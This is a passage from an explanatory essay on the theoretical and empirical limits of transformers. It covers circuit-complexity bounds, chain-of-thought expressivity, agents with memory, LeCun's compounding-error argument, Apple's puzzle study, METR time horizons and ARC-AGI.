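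A threshold circuit of fixed depth can work out which side of a coin is up after repeated turns, because it only has to count the turns and check whether the total is odd or even. Counting doesn't work for swapped cups, because the order of the swaps matters. Swapping positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 turns A B C into B C A, while the same swaps in the opposite order give C A B.

There is still a shortcut for four cups or fewer, because the problem breaks down into a few stages that each amount to counting. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) explains that the problem with five cups can't be broken down this way because the reorderings of five objects have a property that algebraists call non-solvability, which the reorderings of four lack.

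The mathematician David Barrington proved in 1986 that the five-object problem is as hard as any problem in a class called NC¹. Circuits in NC¹ have gates with at most two inputs, and their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. If one fixed-depth transformer could track five cups through a list of swaps of any length, every problem in NC¹ would also be in TC⁰. The impossibility result therefore depends on the two classes being different, which most complexity theorists believe but no one has proved.

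The problem also arises in tasks other than the fairground shell game. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) shows how to encode the reordering of five objects as a series of chess moves, so following a chess game from a bare list of moves is at least as hard as tracking those objects. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) connects the problem to tracking identical objects moving in a video. Tracking who holds what in a story, or the value of a variable in a program, can have the same structure.

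How long does the list have to be before a real model fails? Possibly very long. The swaps don't have to be processed one at a time, because two neighbouring swaps combine into a single reordering, then two of those combine into another, and so on. For 1,024 swaps this takes ten rounds, and doubling the list adds only one more. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that transformers can work in roughly this way, and calculated how far a given number of layers would reach on any task of this type:

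| Layers | Longest input |
|---|---|
| 32 | 107 symbols |
| 80 | about 440,000 symbols |

That is about four extra layers for each doubling of the input length. Widening the network instead is much less efficient, because the width would have to grow faster than any fixed power of the length. When small networks were trained on hard tasks of this kind, the depth they needed also grew roughly with the logarithm of the length.

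If the conjecture is true, no fixed-depth transformer can track the cups through arbitrarily many swaps, but one with 80 layers could in principle track them through more swaps than anybody is likely to list. The theorem therefore has very little practical effect in this example. It would matter more for problems where the required depth grows faster than logarithmically with length.

### Writing the steps down

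A chain of thought removes the difficulty altogether. Suppose the model writes the new order after each swap:

| Swap | Order the model writes |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 3 and 4 | B E D C A |
| 1 and 5 | A E D C B |
| 2 and 3 | A D E C B |
| 1 and 4 | C D E A B |

The model needs only the previous line and the next swap to write each line. Five cups have 120 possible orders and there are ten possible swaps, so a table with 1,200 entries covers every case, and the network never needs more depth than looking up one entry takes. A list of a thousand swaps takes a thousand lines. Li and colleagues describe each written token as resetting the depth to zero.

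They proved a general version of this. A transformer that writes $T$ tokens can reproduce any circuit with $T$ gates, by writing the output of one gate at a time and using attention to find the two earlier values that the next gate needs. In the same year that the first version of that work was under way, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the power of a transformer depends on the length of its chain:

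| Tokens written for an input of length $n$ | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | Little or nothing more |
| About $n$ | The five cups, and any other task that needs a fixed number of internal states |
| Up to a fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems in P |

P is the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. It includes sorting, solving linear equations and finding the shortest route on a map.

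The second row holds because extra width can replace the steps that a short chain adds. For example, ten tokens with two possible values each can form only 1,024 different chains, so a wide enough circuit could try them all at once and keep the one that is consistent.

The constructions make some idealised assumptions, such as attention that divides its weight evenly among the best-matching positions and ignores the rest. A fixed power of the input length can also be an enormous number. If a problem with an input of $n$ tokens takes $n^3$ steps, an input of 1,000 tokens needs a chain of a billion tokens, which a model that writes 100 tokens a second would take almost four months to produce.

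Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to give the result of a series of reorderings of five objects. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly about 20%, which is what guessing among five objects would get. The networks solved the task when they could write one out. To test whether the chains helped only by giving the networks more to learn from, the researchers trained a third group to predict the intermediate orders without being able to read them back. That group did not solve the task, so the benefit evidently came from reading the steps.

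### The argument of "Hallucination Stations"

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, reach a much broader conclusion by counting operations. They estimate that a forward pass on $N$ tokens takes about $N^2d$ operations, where $d$ is the length of each token's vector, and argue that the model can't correctly do a task that needs more. According to their theorem, if a prompt of $N$ tokens contains a task that takes $n^3$ or more operations, where $n$ is smaller than $N$, a language model or an agent built on one "will unavoidably hallucinate" in its response. The proof cites the time hierarchy theorem of 1965, which showed that computers with more time can solve more problems.

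The starting point is sound. The Sikkas measured 109,243,372,873 operations for every 17-token prompt they gave a small Llama model, regardless of how hard the question was.

But the theorem doesn't follow, even for a single pass. Take a prompt of 1,000 tokens and vectors of length 3,000. The budget $N^2d$ is then 3 billion operations, while $n^3$ is less than 1 billion for any $n$ below 1,000, so a task of cost $n^3$ fits within the budget. One of the paper's own examples, multiplying two matrices, has the same problem. Two 100-by-100 matrices have 20,000 entries, so a prompt that contains them has at least 20,000 tokens. $N^2$ alone is then at least 400 million, while the schoolbook method of multiplying the matrices takes one million multiplications.

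Counting operations can also underestimate a task's difficulty. Tracking a thousand swaps takes a thousand look-ups, a tiny fraction of the operations in a forward pass, so by the Sikkas' measure the cups should be easy to track however many swaps there are. The obstacle in the TC⁰ result is that the steps have to happen in sequence, which an operation count doesn't capture.

The more serious objection is that a model performs a forward pass for every token it writes. The Sikkas' first example is to list every string of $k$ tokens from a given set. With two tokens and $k=20$ there are 1,048,576 strings, so the full list runs to about 21 million tokens. Writing it out would be slow and pointless, but no single step is hard, because each string follows from the last by the same rule as counting in binary. The Sikkas also claim, mistakenly, that a model couldn't say how many such strings there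 are. The answer is $2^{20}$, and multiplying twenty 2s together is far less work than writing out the list.

They do consider reasoning models, briefly and with a promise of more rigorous work to come. They doubt that extra tokens help, first because each step still has the same limited cost, and second because the token budget is too small for many tasks. The first reason would work only if the task couldn't be divided into easy steps, and the result about P shows that a very large class of tasks can be. The second reason is a good one, but it is a limit on spending that changes with prices and hardware. (They also point to the failures of reasoning models on long puzzles, which are evidence about performance and can't repair the proof.)

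The time hierarchy theorem does have a proper counterpart for chains of thought. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved in November that

$$\text{CoT}(r(n)) \subsetneq \text{CoT}\left(r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}\right)$$

where $\text{CoT}(r(n))$ is the set of problems that transformers can solve with about $r(n)$ written steps, $r(n)$ is at least $n$, and $\varepsilon$ can be any positive number. For example, chains whose length grows as $n^{2.1}$ can solve some problems that chains of length $n^2$ cannot. Unlike the result about the cups, this one needs no unproved conjecture. So the Sikkas are right that any fixed budget leaves some problems out of reach, but the budget that matters is the length of the whole chain. The same is true of every computer.

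Tools weaken the argument further. The Sikkas claim that one agent generally can't check another's work, because checking takes at least as much computation as doing the work. Matrix multiplication is a well-known counterexample. One can check whether $AB=C$ by choosing a random vector $r$ of 0s and 1s and comparing $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, this takes about 3 million multiplications instead of a billion. Each trial catches a wrong answer at least half the time, so after 20 trials the chance of missing one is below one in a million.

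Their other example is verifying that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, which they say means comparing about $10^{17}$ routes. That many comparisons are needed only if each route must be checked individually. A standard method called dynamic programming needs about 400 million steps, and an agent that can write and run a short program could use it. The Sikkas concede that several models working together, or a model combined with more rigorous software, can do more than a single model. Most agents are combinations of this sort, so the concession is hard to reconcile with a theorem that includes "an LLM-based agent".

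A more modest version of their warning still holds. A model that has to answer briefly and without tools can do only a limited amount of computation. It may give a confident answer to a question that needs more, which is a good reason to let it run code.

### A single transformer and an agent with memory

Some researchers have made the much stronger claim that transformers are Turing complete, which would let them solve problems outside P. A Turing machine is an imaginary computer with a finite set of rules and an unlimited tape that it can read and rewrite. A system is Turing complete if it can compute anything that some Turing machine can, which is anything that any known kind of computer can compute given enough time and memory.

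Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *The Turing-Completeness of Autoregressive Transformers Relies Heavily on Context Management*, object that most proofs of this claim change the transformer as the input grows. They give it a longer context or more precise numbers, so they are really about a family of transformers, one for each length. A product has one set of weights, one maximum context and one level of precision. What it can compute then depends on what the surrounding software does when the text no longer fits:

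| When the text outgrows the context | What the whole system can compute |
|---|---|
| The model replaces older text with a summary | No more than a machine with a fixed amount of memory |
| The software feeds the text through in order and puts each new token at the back of the queue | Whatever a computer can do with memory proportional to the input |
| The model can read and write an outside memory | Anything a Turing machine can |

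The system in the first row can't reliably tell whether two arbitrarily long texts are identical, much as a person couldn't check one encyclopaedia against another from a one-page summary of the first. A fixed-size summary can still take a huge number of different values, about $10^{4699}$ for 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Cui and colleagues also point out that a system that can run Python programs is Turing complete whatever the transformer does, so its Turing completeness isn't evidence of what the transformer itself can compute.

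Qiao, Yu and colleagues proved both halves of the contrast in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (September 2026). One half is that a single fixed transformer isn't Turing complete on inputs of unlimited length, even with a chain of thought. They proved three versions of this result, each with its own assumptions.

The version closest to real models assumes finite precision. As the input gets longer, the position encodings start to repeat and some attention weights become so small that they round to zero. Eventually the network gives the same answer to inputs that need different ones, such as sums that differ only in how many times "+1" appears, so no such network can do arithmetic correctly at every length.

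The second version allows infinite precision but requires the model to prefer the right token by some fixed margin. Attention averages over the whole input, so in a long text a single token has little influence. If somebody changes one token (other than the last) in an input of length $n$, the output of a network with $L$ layers moves by at most

$$C\,\frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n}$$

where $C$ depends on the network. This shrinks towards zero, so sooner or later changing one digit in a sum can't move the output by the required margin. But it may be very much later. With two layers and $C=1$, the bound is about 0.007 at a thousand tokens. With 32 layers it is about $10^{29}$ at a million tokens, which rules out nothing, and for long inputs it doesn't fall below 1 until $n$ passes roughly $10^{68}$.

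The third version drops the margin and concerns the probability that training produces a transformer that gets every input right. That probability is zero if training spreads the weights over a continuous range, if small changes to the input often change the answer, and if each input has only a limited number of acceptable chains of thought. This standard is very strict, since a single mistake on one extremely long sum would be enough to fail it. Qiao and colleagues leave open whether an infinitely precise transformer could be Turing complete without any of these assumptions.

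By contrast, Qiao and colleagues proved that for any Turing machine there is an agent built from transformers that computes the same thing. The agent has a memory, one transformer that decides whether to continue, another that carries out the next step, and a few simple tools that fetch text from the memory, write results back and check for the end. (A single transformer with suitable prompts can do both jobs.) The agent runs in a loop, and each pass reproduces one step of the Turing machine. The transformers have finite precision and a fixed number of layers. The tools are the same for every Turing machine, so they aren't what solves the problem.

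The memory must be able to grow without limit, which no real disk can do, and the researchers constructed the weights instead of training them. Still, the theorem is a precise example of a harness removing a limit that the transformer has on its own.

In their experiment, three fairly small models were given 1,300 arithmetic expressions with between 1 and 30 operators. Each model either answered in a single response, with written reasoning allowed, or worked as an agent that chose one operation at a time, calculated it and stored the result. At 30 operators, the agents were more accurate by 18 to 35 percentage points. For GLM4.5-air, mathematical failures fell from 341 to 126, although failures such as badly formatted output rose from 11 to 90. On short expressions, the agents sometimes did no better or slightly worse, because every extra step was another chance to make a mistake. Expressions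 with 30 operators are far too short for the theorem to matter, so the experiment is better evidence that dividing up the work helps than that a single transformer had reached a theoretical limit.

### What training finds

Nearly all the positive results above show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. A proof that no weights can do a task, however, also rules out learning it.

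Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, studied whether a model that learns from short chains of thought can write longer ones. They used an idealised model of training in which the learner fits every example up to some length and prefers simple solutions. For transformers with a fixed vocabulary and the usual position encodings, their guarantee that the learned solution extends to longer inputs covers only problems in TC⁰. So a chain of thought gives a transformer extra power if its weights are set by hand, but the transformer may not gain that power through training.

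One obstacle is finding the right place in a long text. To write line 500 of the cup example, the model must find swap 500 in the list, and a model trained only on lists of 30 may fail to find it. Kraus and colleagues address this by giving each item its own label, called a signpost token. Another obstacle is finding the latest of the many values an item has had. To address this, the model writes down each change ("position 2: A becomes E") instead of just the new value, so it can work out the present value by counting changes. They proved that, with both methods and an unlimited supply of labels, a transformer can learn to imitate any Turing machine in a way that extends to longer inputs.

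The tests used networks of 25 million weights, trained on sequences of up to 30 items and tested on up to 60. On the five-object task, networks given only signposts stayed accurate on sequences up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding the record of changes improved them further. These figures come from the best three training runs in each condition, so they reflect possible performance more than typical performance. Similar formatting in the prompt also helped ordinary language models, including a Llama model with 70 billion weights.

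The theory of what transformers learn is still incomplete. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) compares strings built from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" with strings built from "ab" and "aabb". The two tasks look almost the same, yet transformers extend one to longer strings much better than the other, and earlier theory didn't predict the difference. We therefore can't confidently deduce what a much larger model will learn from a theorem about what it could represent.

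### Whether brains face similar bounds

A brain also has a finite number of parts and limited precision. Nobody can multiply a pair of million-digit numbers in their head, so a person without paper would fail the same test of unlimited length as a fixed transformer. A person with plenty of paper is similar to the agent with memory. Alan Turing based his machine on a human clerk calculating with pencil and paper.

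The resemblance is weaker in depth. Neurons take several milliseconds to respond, so a person who recognises a face in half a second can have used only about a hundred sequential steps, close to the number of layers in a large transformer. But activity in the brain feeds back into itself, and a person can keep thinking before answering. Someone watching the cups can update a mental picture after every swap without writing anything. A standard transformer has to produce a token to get the same benefit, although some other network designs do not. This comparison is rough because researchers have no agreed mathematical model of the brain from which to prove a theorem like Merrill and Sabharwal's.

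None of the schemes for scoring AGI described earlier requires a system to handle inputs of unlimited length, and no human could pass one that did. These bounds would show that transformers can't be AGI only if they limited performance on tasks that people can do. None of the theorems establishes such a limit for a model with a chain of thought and somewhere to keep notes.

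## Whether errors add up over long tasks

The proofs about chains of thought assume that a model gets every step right, but real models make mistakes, and a longer task gives them more chances to make one. Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer and Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, has argued that this dooms language models however well developers train them.

### LeCun's argument

Language models are autoregressive, meaning that they generate each token from the tokens before it, including their own. LeCun pictures the possible answers to a question as a branching tree in which only some branches are correct. Let $e$ be the probability that any one token leaves the correct branches, and suppose that no later token can get back to them. In posts that the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, he gives the probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct as

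$$(1-e)^n$$

If $e$ is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 1,000 tokens has a 0.004% chance. Training can make $e$ smaller, but LeCun says it can't eliminate the problem. Halving $e$ to 0.5% only doubles the length at which an answer has a 50% chance of being correct, from 69 tokens to 138. He proposes to stop generating text autoregressively. In September 2025 he was still presenting slides that called autoregressive models "doomed", alongside an alternative design of his own, according to PPC Land.

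*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), a post on a Stanford website, accepts the algebra but questions whether the assumptions fit the systems people run. The argument assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't recover from them. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman.

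When errors cluster on certain questions instead of occurring independently, the average error rate is a very poor guide to how often long answers succeed. Suppose a model understands half of the questions and has an error rate of 0.01% per token on those, but 1.99% on the other half. The average is still 1%. On answers of 1,000 tokens, it would get about 90% of the first half right and almost none of the second. Its overall success rate would be about 45%, compared with 0.004% if every token had an independent 1% chance of error.

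The other assumption, that errors are permanent, was more plausible for early language models. Writers usually correct their mistakes before publishing, so a model trained only to predict published text sees few examples of somebody noticing an error and correcting it. Reinforcement learning changes this because, when the reward depends on the final answer, training can reinforce a chain of thought that goes wrong, backtracks and ends up correct.

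The formula also isn't specific to transformers. A person who made an irreparable mistake on 1% of steps would be just as unlikely to finish a task of 1,000 steps. People complete long projects partly because they catch many of their mistakes and partly because many of the rest don't matter.

### Adding a check

A check after each step changes the numbers a great deal. Suppose the model still makes an error on 1% of steps, but a check catches 99% of those errors and the model then redoes the step correctly. The rate of errors that get through is 1% of 1%, or 0.01%:

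| Steps | Success without a check | Success with a check |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 37% |

With the check, the model can manage tasks about 100 times longer, which would otherwise take a hundredfold improvement in the model itself. The success rate still falls exponentially with task length.

Repeated checks can catch even more errors. A programmer who runs a full set of tests after every change has many chances to find an old bug. If each run had a fresh 99% chance of catching any remaining errors, only errors from the last few steps would be likely to remain, and success would hardly depend on the length of the task. In practice, the tests miss some errors every time, and those accumulate. If one error in a thousand is of this kind, the permanent error rate is 0.001% per step, and the model has a 37% chance of completing 100,000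 steps without making such an error.

LeCun's formula is therefore a reasonable description of errors that nobody ever catches. How common those are in real systems is an empirical question.

### Apple's puzzles

The best-known evidence that reasoning models break down on long problems came from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make gradually harder, with software to check every move:

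- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, the solver swaps a row of red checkers with a row of blue ones, using a single empty space.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
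- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks to match a target.

Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared models that write a long chain of thought (Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its "thinking" mode and DeepSeek-R1) with closely related models that don't. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. They took 25 samples from each model at each puzzle size and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens.

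On the easiest puzzles, the models without a chain of thought matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped at medium difficulty. Beyond a certain puzzle size, which varied by model, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. The reasoning models wrote longer chains as the puzzles got harder, but near the point where accuracy collapsed, the chains became shorter again, even though most were well below the length limit. This effect was strongest in o3-mini.

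Tower of Hanoi with $n$ discs takes at least $2^n-1$ moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the work. The next table assumes that writing down a move takes ten tokens, and adds the chance of a perfect solution if the model has a constant 1% error rate per move and never recovers:

| Discs | Moves | Tokens to list them | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% |
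| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Practically zero |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Practically zero |

A steady error rate would therefore look like a sudden collapse on a graph of accuracy against the number of discs. Shojaee and colleagues saw the models start to fail at seven or eight discs, roughly where this simple calculation puts the collapse. Judging by accuracy alone, LeCun's formula could explain their result without any special point at which reasoning stops.

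Some of Shojaee and colleagues' other results don't fit a steady error rate. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often made about 100 correct moves before its first mistake with ten discs, but fewer than 50 with twelve. It solved the 31-move version almost perfectly but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves, usually going wrong by about the fourth. The researchers suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few in training. If so, familiarity with a puzzle affected performance more than its length did.

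### The dispute over the puzzles

Critics correctly objected that solutions to the largest Hanoi puzzles didn't fit within the models' output limits. On the assumption above, a list of moves for 15 discs would take about five times the 64,000 tokens allowed. The prompt required a complete list in both the chain of thought and the answer, so even 12 discs would need about 82,000 tokens.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped puzzles with more than 12 discs and pointed out that the failures began much earlier. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came about 40 moves in, when the list would have been a few hundred tokens long. Output limits can't directly explain errors that early, but they may help to explain the shorter chains if models stopped working on lists that looked too long to finish.

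*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked several models for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 discs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though the comment describes the test as preliminary. It argues that the number of moves is a bad measure of difficulty because each move follows from a trivial rule.

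Shojaee and colleagues reply that the program is a textbook exercise that probably appears in the training data, so producing it is little evidence of reasoning. They compare a model using tools to a student using software in an integration exam. They also put the algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, but the models failed at about the same point. This is a real weakness in a model without tools, though few people would carry out 4,095 moves by hand without a mistake either. It is much less of a weakness in a system that can write the program and run it.

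*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which repeated two of the experiments, notes that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues have since restricted that analysis to fewer than six pairs of actors and agents. They say their conclusion survives because most models already failed with three pairs, which is solvable. In the repeated Tower of Hanoi experiment, models still struggled beyond about eight discs, so the criticisms account for only part of the original finding.

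Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether random choices between likely tokens caused the failures. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of the eight-disc puzzles with some randomness, but none when it always had to take the most likely token. This rules out unlucky sampling as the main cause, but errors could still be accumulating, since the most likely token can also be wrong.

### How METR measures long tasks

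The puzzles required long lists of simple moves, which is unusual work. METR measures time horizons on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that people might be paid to do. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task has to be a single piece of work in which later steps depend on earlier ones, so solving a thousand one-hour maths problems counts as doing a one-hour task a thousand times.

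METR first pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve for the probability of success:

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/t_{50})^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a human, $t_{50}$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of $t$ at which the curve gives an 80% success rate. Both horizons are measured in human time, and the agent usually finishes several times faster.

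If errors accumulated at a constant rate per minute of human time, success would instead follow $p(t)=2^{-t/t_{50}}$, and the 50% horizon would always be 3.1 times the 80% horizon. The measured gaps are wider:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 h | About 70 min | About 10 |
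| Claude Mythos Preview (spring 2026) | About 16 h or more | About 4 h | About 4 or more |
| Constant error rate | | | 3.1 |

The GPT-5 figures come from METR, as quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. The 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), which attributes both the 70 minutes and the 12 hours to GPT-6, although 12 hours is METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. Naam gives the 4 hours for Mythos Preview, somewhat more than the 3.1 hours in the Forecasting Research Institute's report. These are the latest models on the task suite METR used until November 2026. When Metavert consulted the data in October for *METR Benchmarking*, METR had added no models since May 8.

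### What the gap shows

If errors accumulated at a constant rate, GPT-5's 80% horizon would imply a 50% horizon of 78 minutes, but its 50% horizon was 137 minutes. It did better on long tasks than its results on short ones would predict. The same gap means that it failed surprisingly often on short tasks. Based on its 50% horizon, a constant error rate would give GPT-5 a 99% horizon of about two minutes, but extending METR's curve that far gives about half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because measuring one would take many more very short tasks.

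The most likely explanation is that failure depends heavily on the task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six attempts on about a third and failed in all six on another third. If each attempt had been an independent coin toss, it would have succeeded every time on only one task in 64 and failed every time on the same proportion. Errors bunch together here as they did in the earlier example, which is strong evidence against applying one error rate to all tasks.

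The exact ratios are less reliable, because both horizons come from the same fitted curve and the gap between them partly reflects the shape METR chose. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models with a more flexible curve and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. This is hard to reconcile with steadily accumulating errors. It also makes GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes very imprecise, because task length has almost no effect on difficulty in that range.

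Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, which is too few to measure performance on long tasks reliably (METR, 2026). *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. A commenter in *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* noticed that some models did better on tasks of 8 to 16 hours than on tasks of 2 to 4 hours.

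The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tried several ways of handling uncertainty in the human times, and each changed the rate at which horizons double by less than 10%. But one kind of error in those times could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3. METR's method also leaves out people who tried a task and failed. Counting them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, because people fail at long tasks too.

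LeCun was right that halving the error rate only doubles the length of task a model can manage. But in less than a year, the best 80% horizon rose from 25 minutes to 3 or 4 hours, which corresponds to a seven- to tenfold fall in the error rate, or about three halvings. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus attributes much of the recent improvement to tools such as code interpreters and verification, and much less to bigger models. If he is right, the gains came largely from catching errors, as we would expect from the arithmetic of checks. That would support the claim that transformers can be one part of AGI more than the claim that scaling alone will get there.

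### Work that is hard to check

METR's tasks make it unusually easy to recover from mistakes. Software can score all of them automatically, and a single mistake has severe consequences in very few of them. METR acknowledges this, and Witkin emphasises it in *Against the METR graph*. An agent can usually repair a program it breaks in a test, but it can't restore a customer's only copy of a database after deleting it. LeCun's assumption of no recovery is correct for steps like that.

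Figures from real work are lower. Naam calculates that AI agents at OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, after adjusting for unclear requests and faulty tools. The figure for Google is about 9 minutes. If the error rate were constant, 80% success at 16 minutes would mean about 8% at three hours. But according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. With a constant error rate, doubling the length would have cut success from 46% to about 21%.

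Staff chose which tasks to hand over and may have kept the long ones that looked hopeless, so this comparison probably overstates how well the agents perform. The kind of work also made a large difference. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. As on METR's tests, the kind of task would often have predicted success better than its length.

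In November, METR published a larger set of tasks, including longer and more open-ended ones, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but the models were weaker where success depended on judgment. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

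Compounding errors may well remain a serious problem in long research tasks. A coding agent gets test results within seconds, and developers can reward it for fixing a failure. An agent that chooses a poor research question may get no such feedback for months, and everything it does in the meantime builds on the mistake.

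## ARC-AGI, a test of learning unfamiliar tasks

METR's time horizons measure how much work an AI agent can do, mostly in fields such as programming, where developers have trained it heavily. François Chollet regards skill that can be gained from training data as weak evidence of intelligence. In 2019 he began an alternative, ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles and games that are meant to be impossible to prepare for. Language models did badly on the first version for so long that sceptics often cited it as evidence against scaling. By November 2026 the best model had scored over 95% on all three versions.

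### Two formulas for intelligence

In 2007 Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, who had earlier suggested the name AGI, summed up many existing definitions of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turned the phrase into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $E$ contains every environment a computer could simulate, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones. An environment's weight is 1/1,024 if its shortest program is 10 bits long and about one in a million if it is 20 bits long. Nobody can use the formula directly as a test, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment.

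Chollet's complaint about measures of this kind was that they credit success however the agent came by it. If designers build the winning strategy for a game into an agent, it scores at least as well as an agent that works out the strategy in an hour. (Slow learning does cost something, because an agent earns less reward while it learns.) His 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the weights for how much each task matters and how likely each course of training is, his formula comes to

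$$I=\text{average over tasks of}\;\;\theta\times\frac{D}{P+X}$$

where $\theta$ is the level of skill the system reaches, $D$ is how far the task goes beyond the examples in training, $P$ is the relevant knowledge the system started with, and $X$ is the experience it needed. Suppose two systems become equally good at a game with $D=10$ and $P=1$. If one needed 1 unit of experience and the other 99, the ratio is 5 for the first and 0.1 for the second, so the first counts as 50 times more intelligent on this task. Legg and Hutter's formula would put them much closer together if both had plenty of time to use the skill afterwards.

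The weak point of Chollet's formula is $P$, because nobody can say how much relevant knowledge a model absorbed from a large part of the internet. His tests avoid this problem by using tasks that need very little knowledge and that the test-taker hasn't met before.

### Coloured grids

Each task in ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet published in 2019, has a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts. Willison (2024) picked out a task that OpenAI's o3 model had failed, in which the test-taker has to draw lines between single blue squares and colour in blue any rectangle that a line crosses.

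Every ARC-AGI task has a different rule. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the tasks assume only knowledge that children typically have before age four, such as what an object is and how to count. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the format but made the rules harder to find, with several steps or with symbols whose meaning the solver has to infer. A hypothetical task might have a key in one corner that pairs each colour with a number of holes, which the solver would use to recolour every shape. People take about five minutes per task, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. At least two people solved each task, but *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* gives the human average as 60%, and *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* calculates it as 53% or lower.

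### What changed when models began to adapt

GPT-3 scored 0% on the first version of ARC-AGI in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison reproduced. Developers had scaled up their models enormously in between. A brute-force search through combinations of simple operations had already reached about 20% in 2020.

Scores had stalled until two methods raised them in 2024. The first, test-time training, adjusts a network's weights after it receives the task. Software can make extra practice examples from the demonstration pairs, for instance by rotating the grids or swapping colours, and briefly train the network on them before it answers. This method scored 53.5%. The second was reasoning, in which the model writes a long chain of thought, testing a rule against the examples and trying another if it fails on one of them. In December 2024, the reasoning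 model o3 scored 75.7% within a $10,000 spending limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

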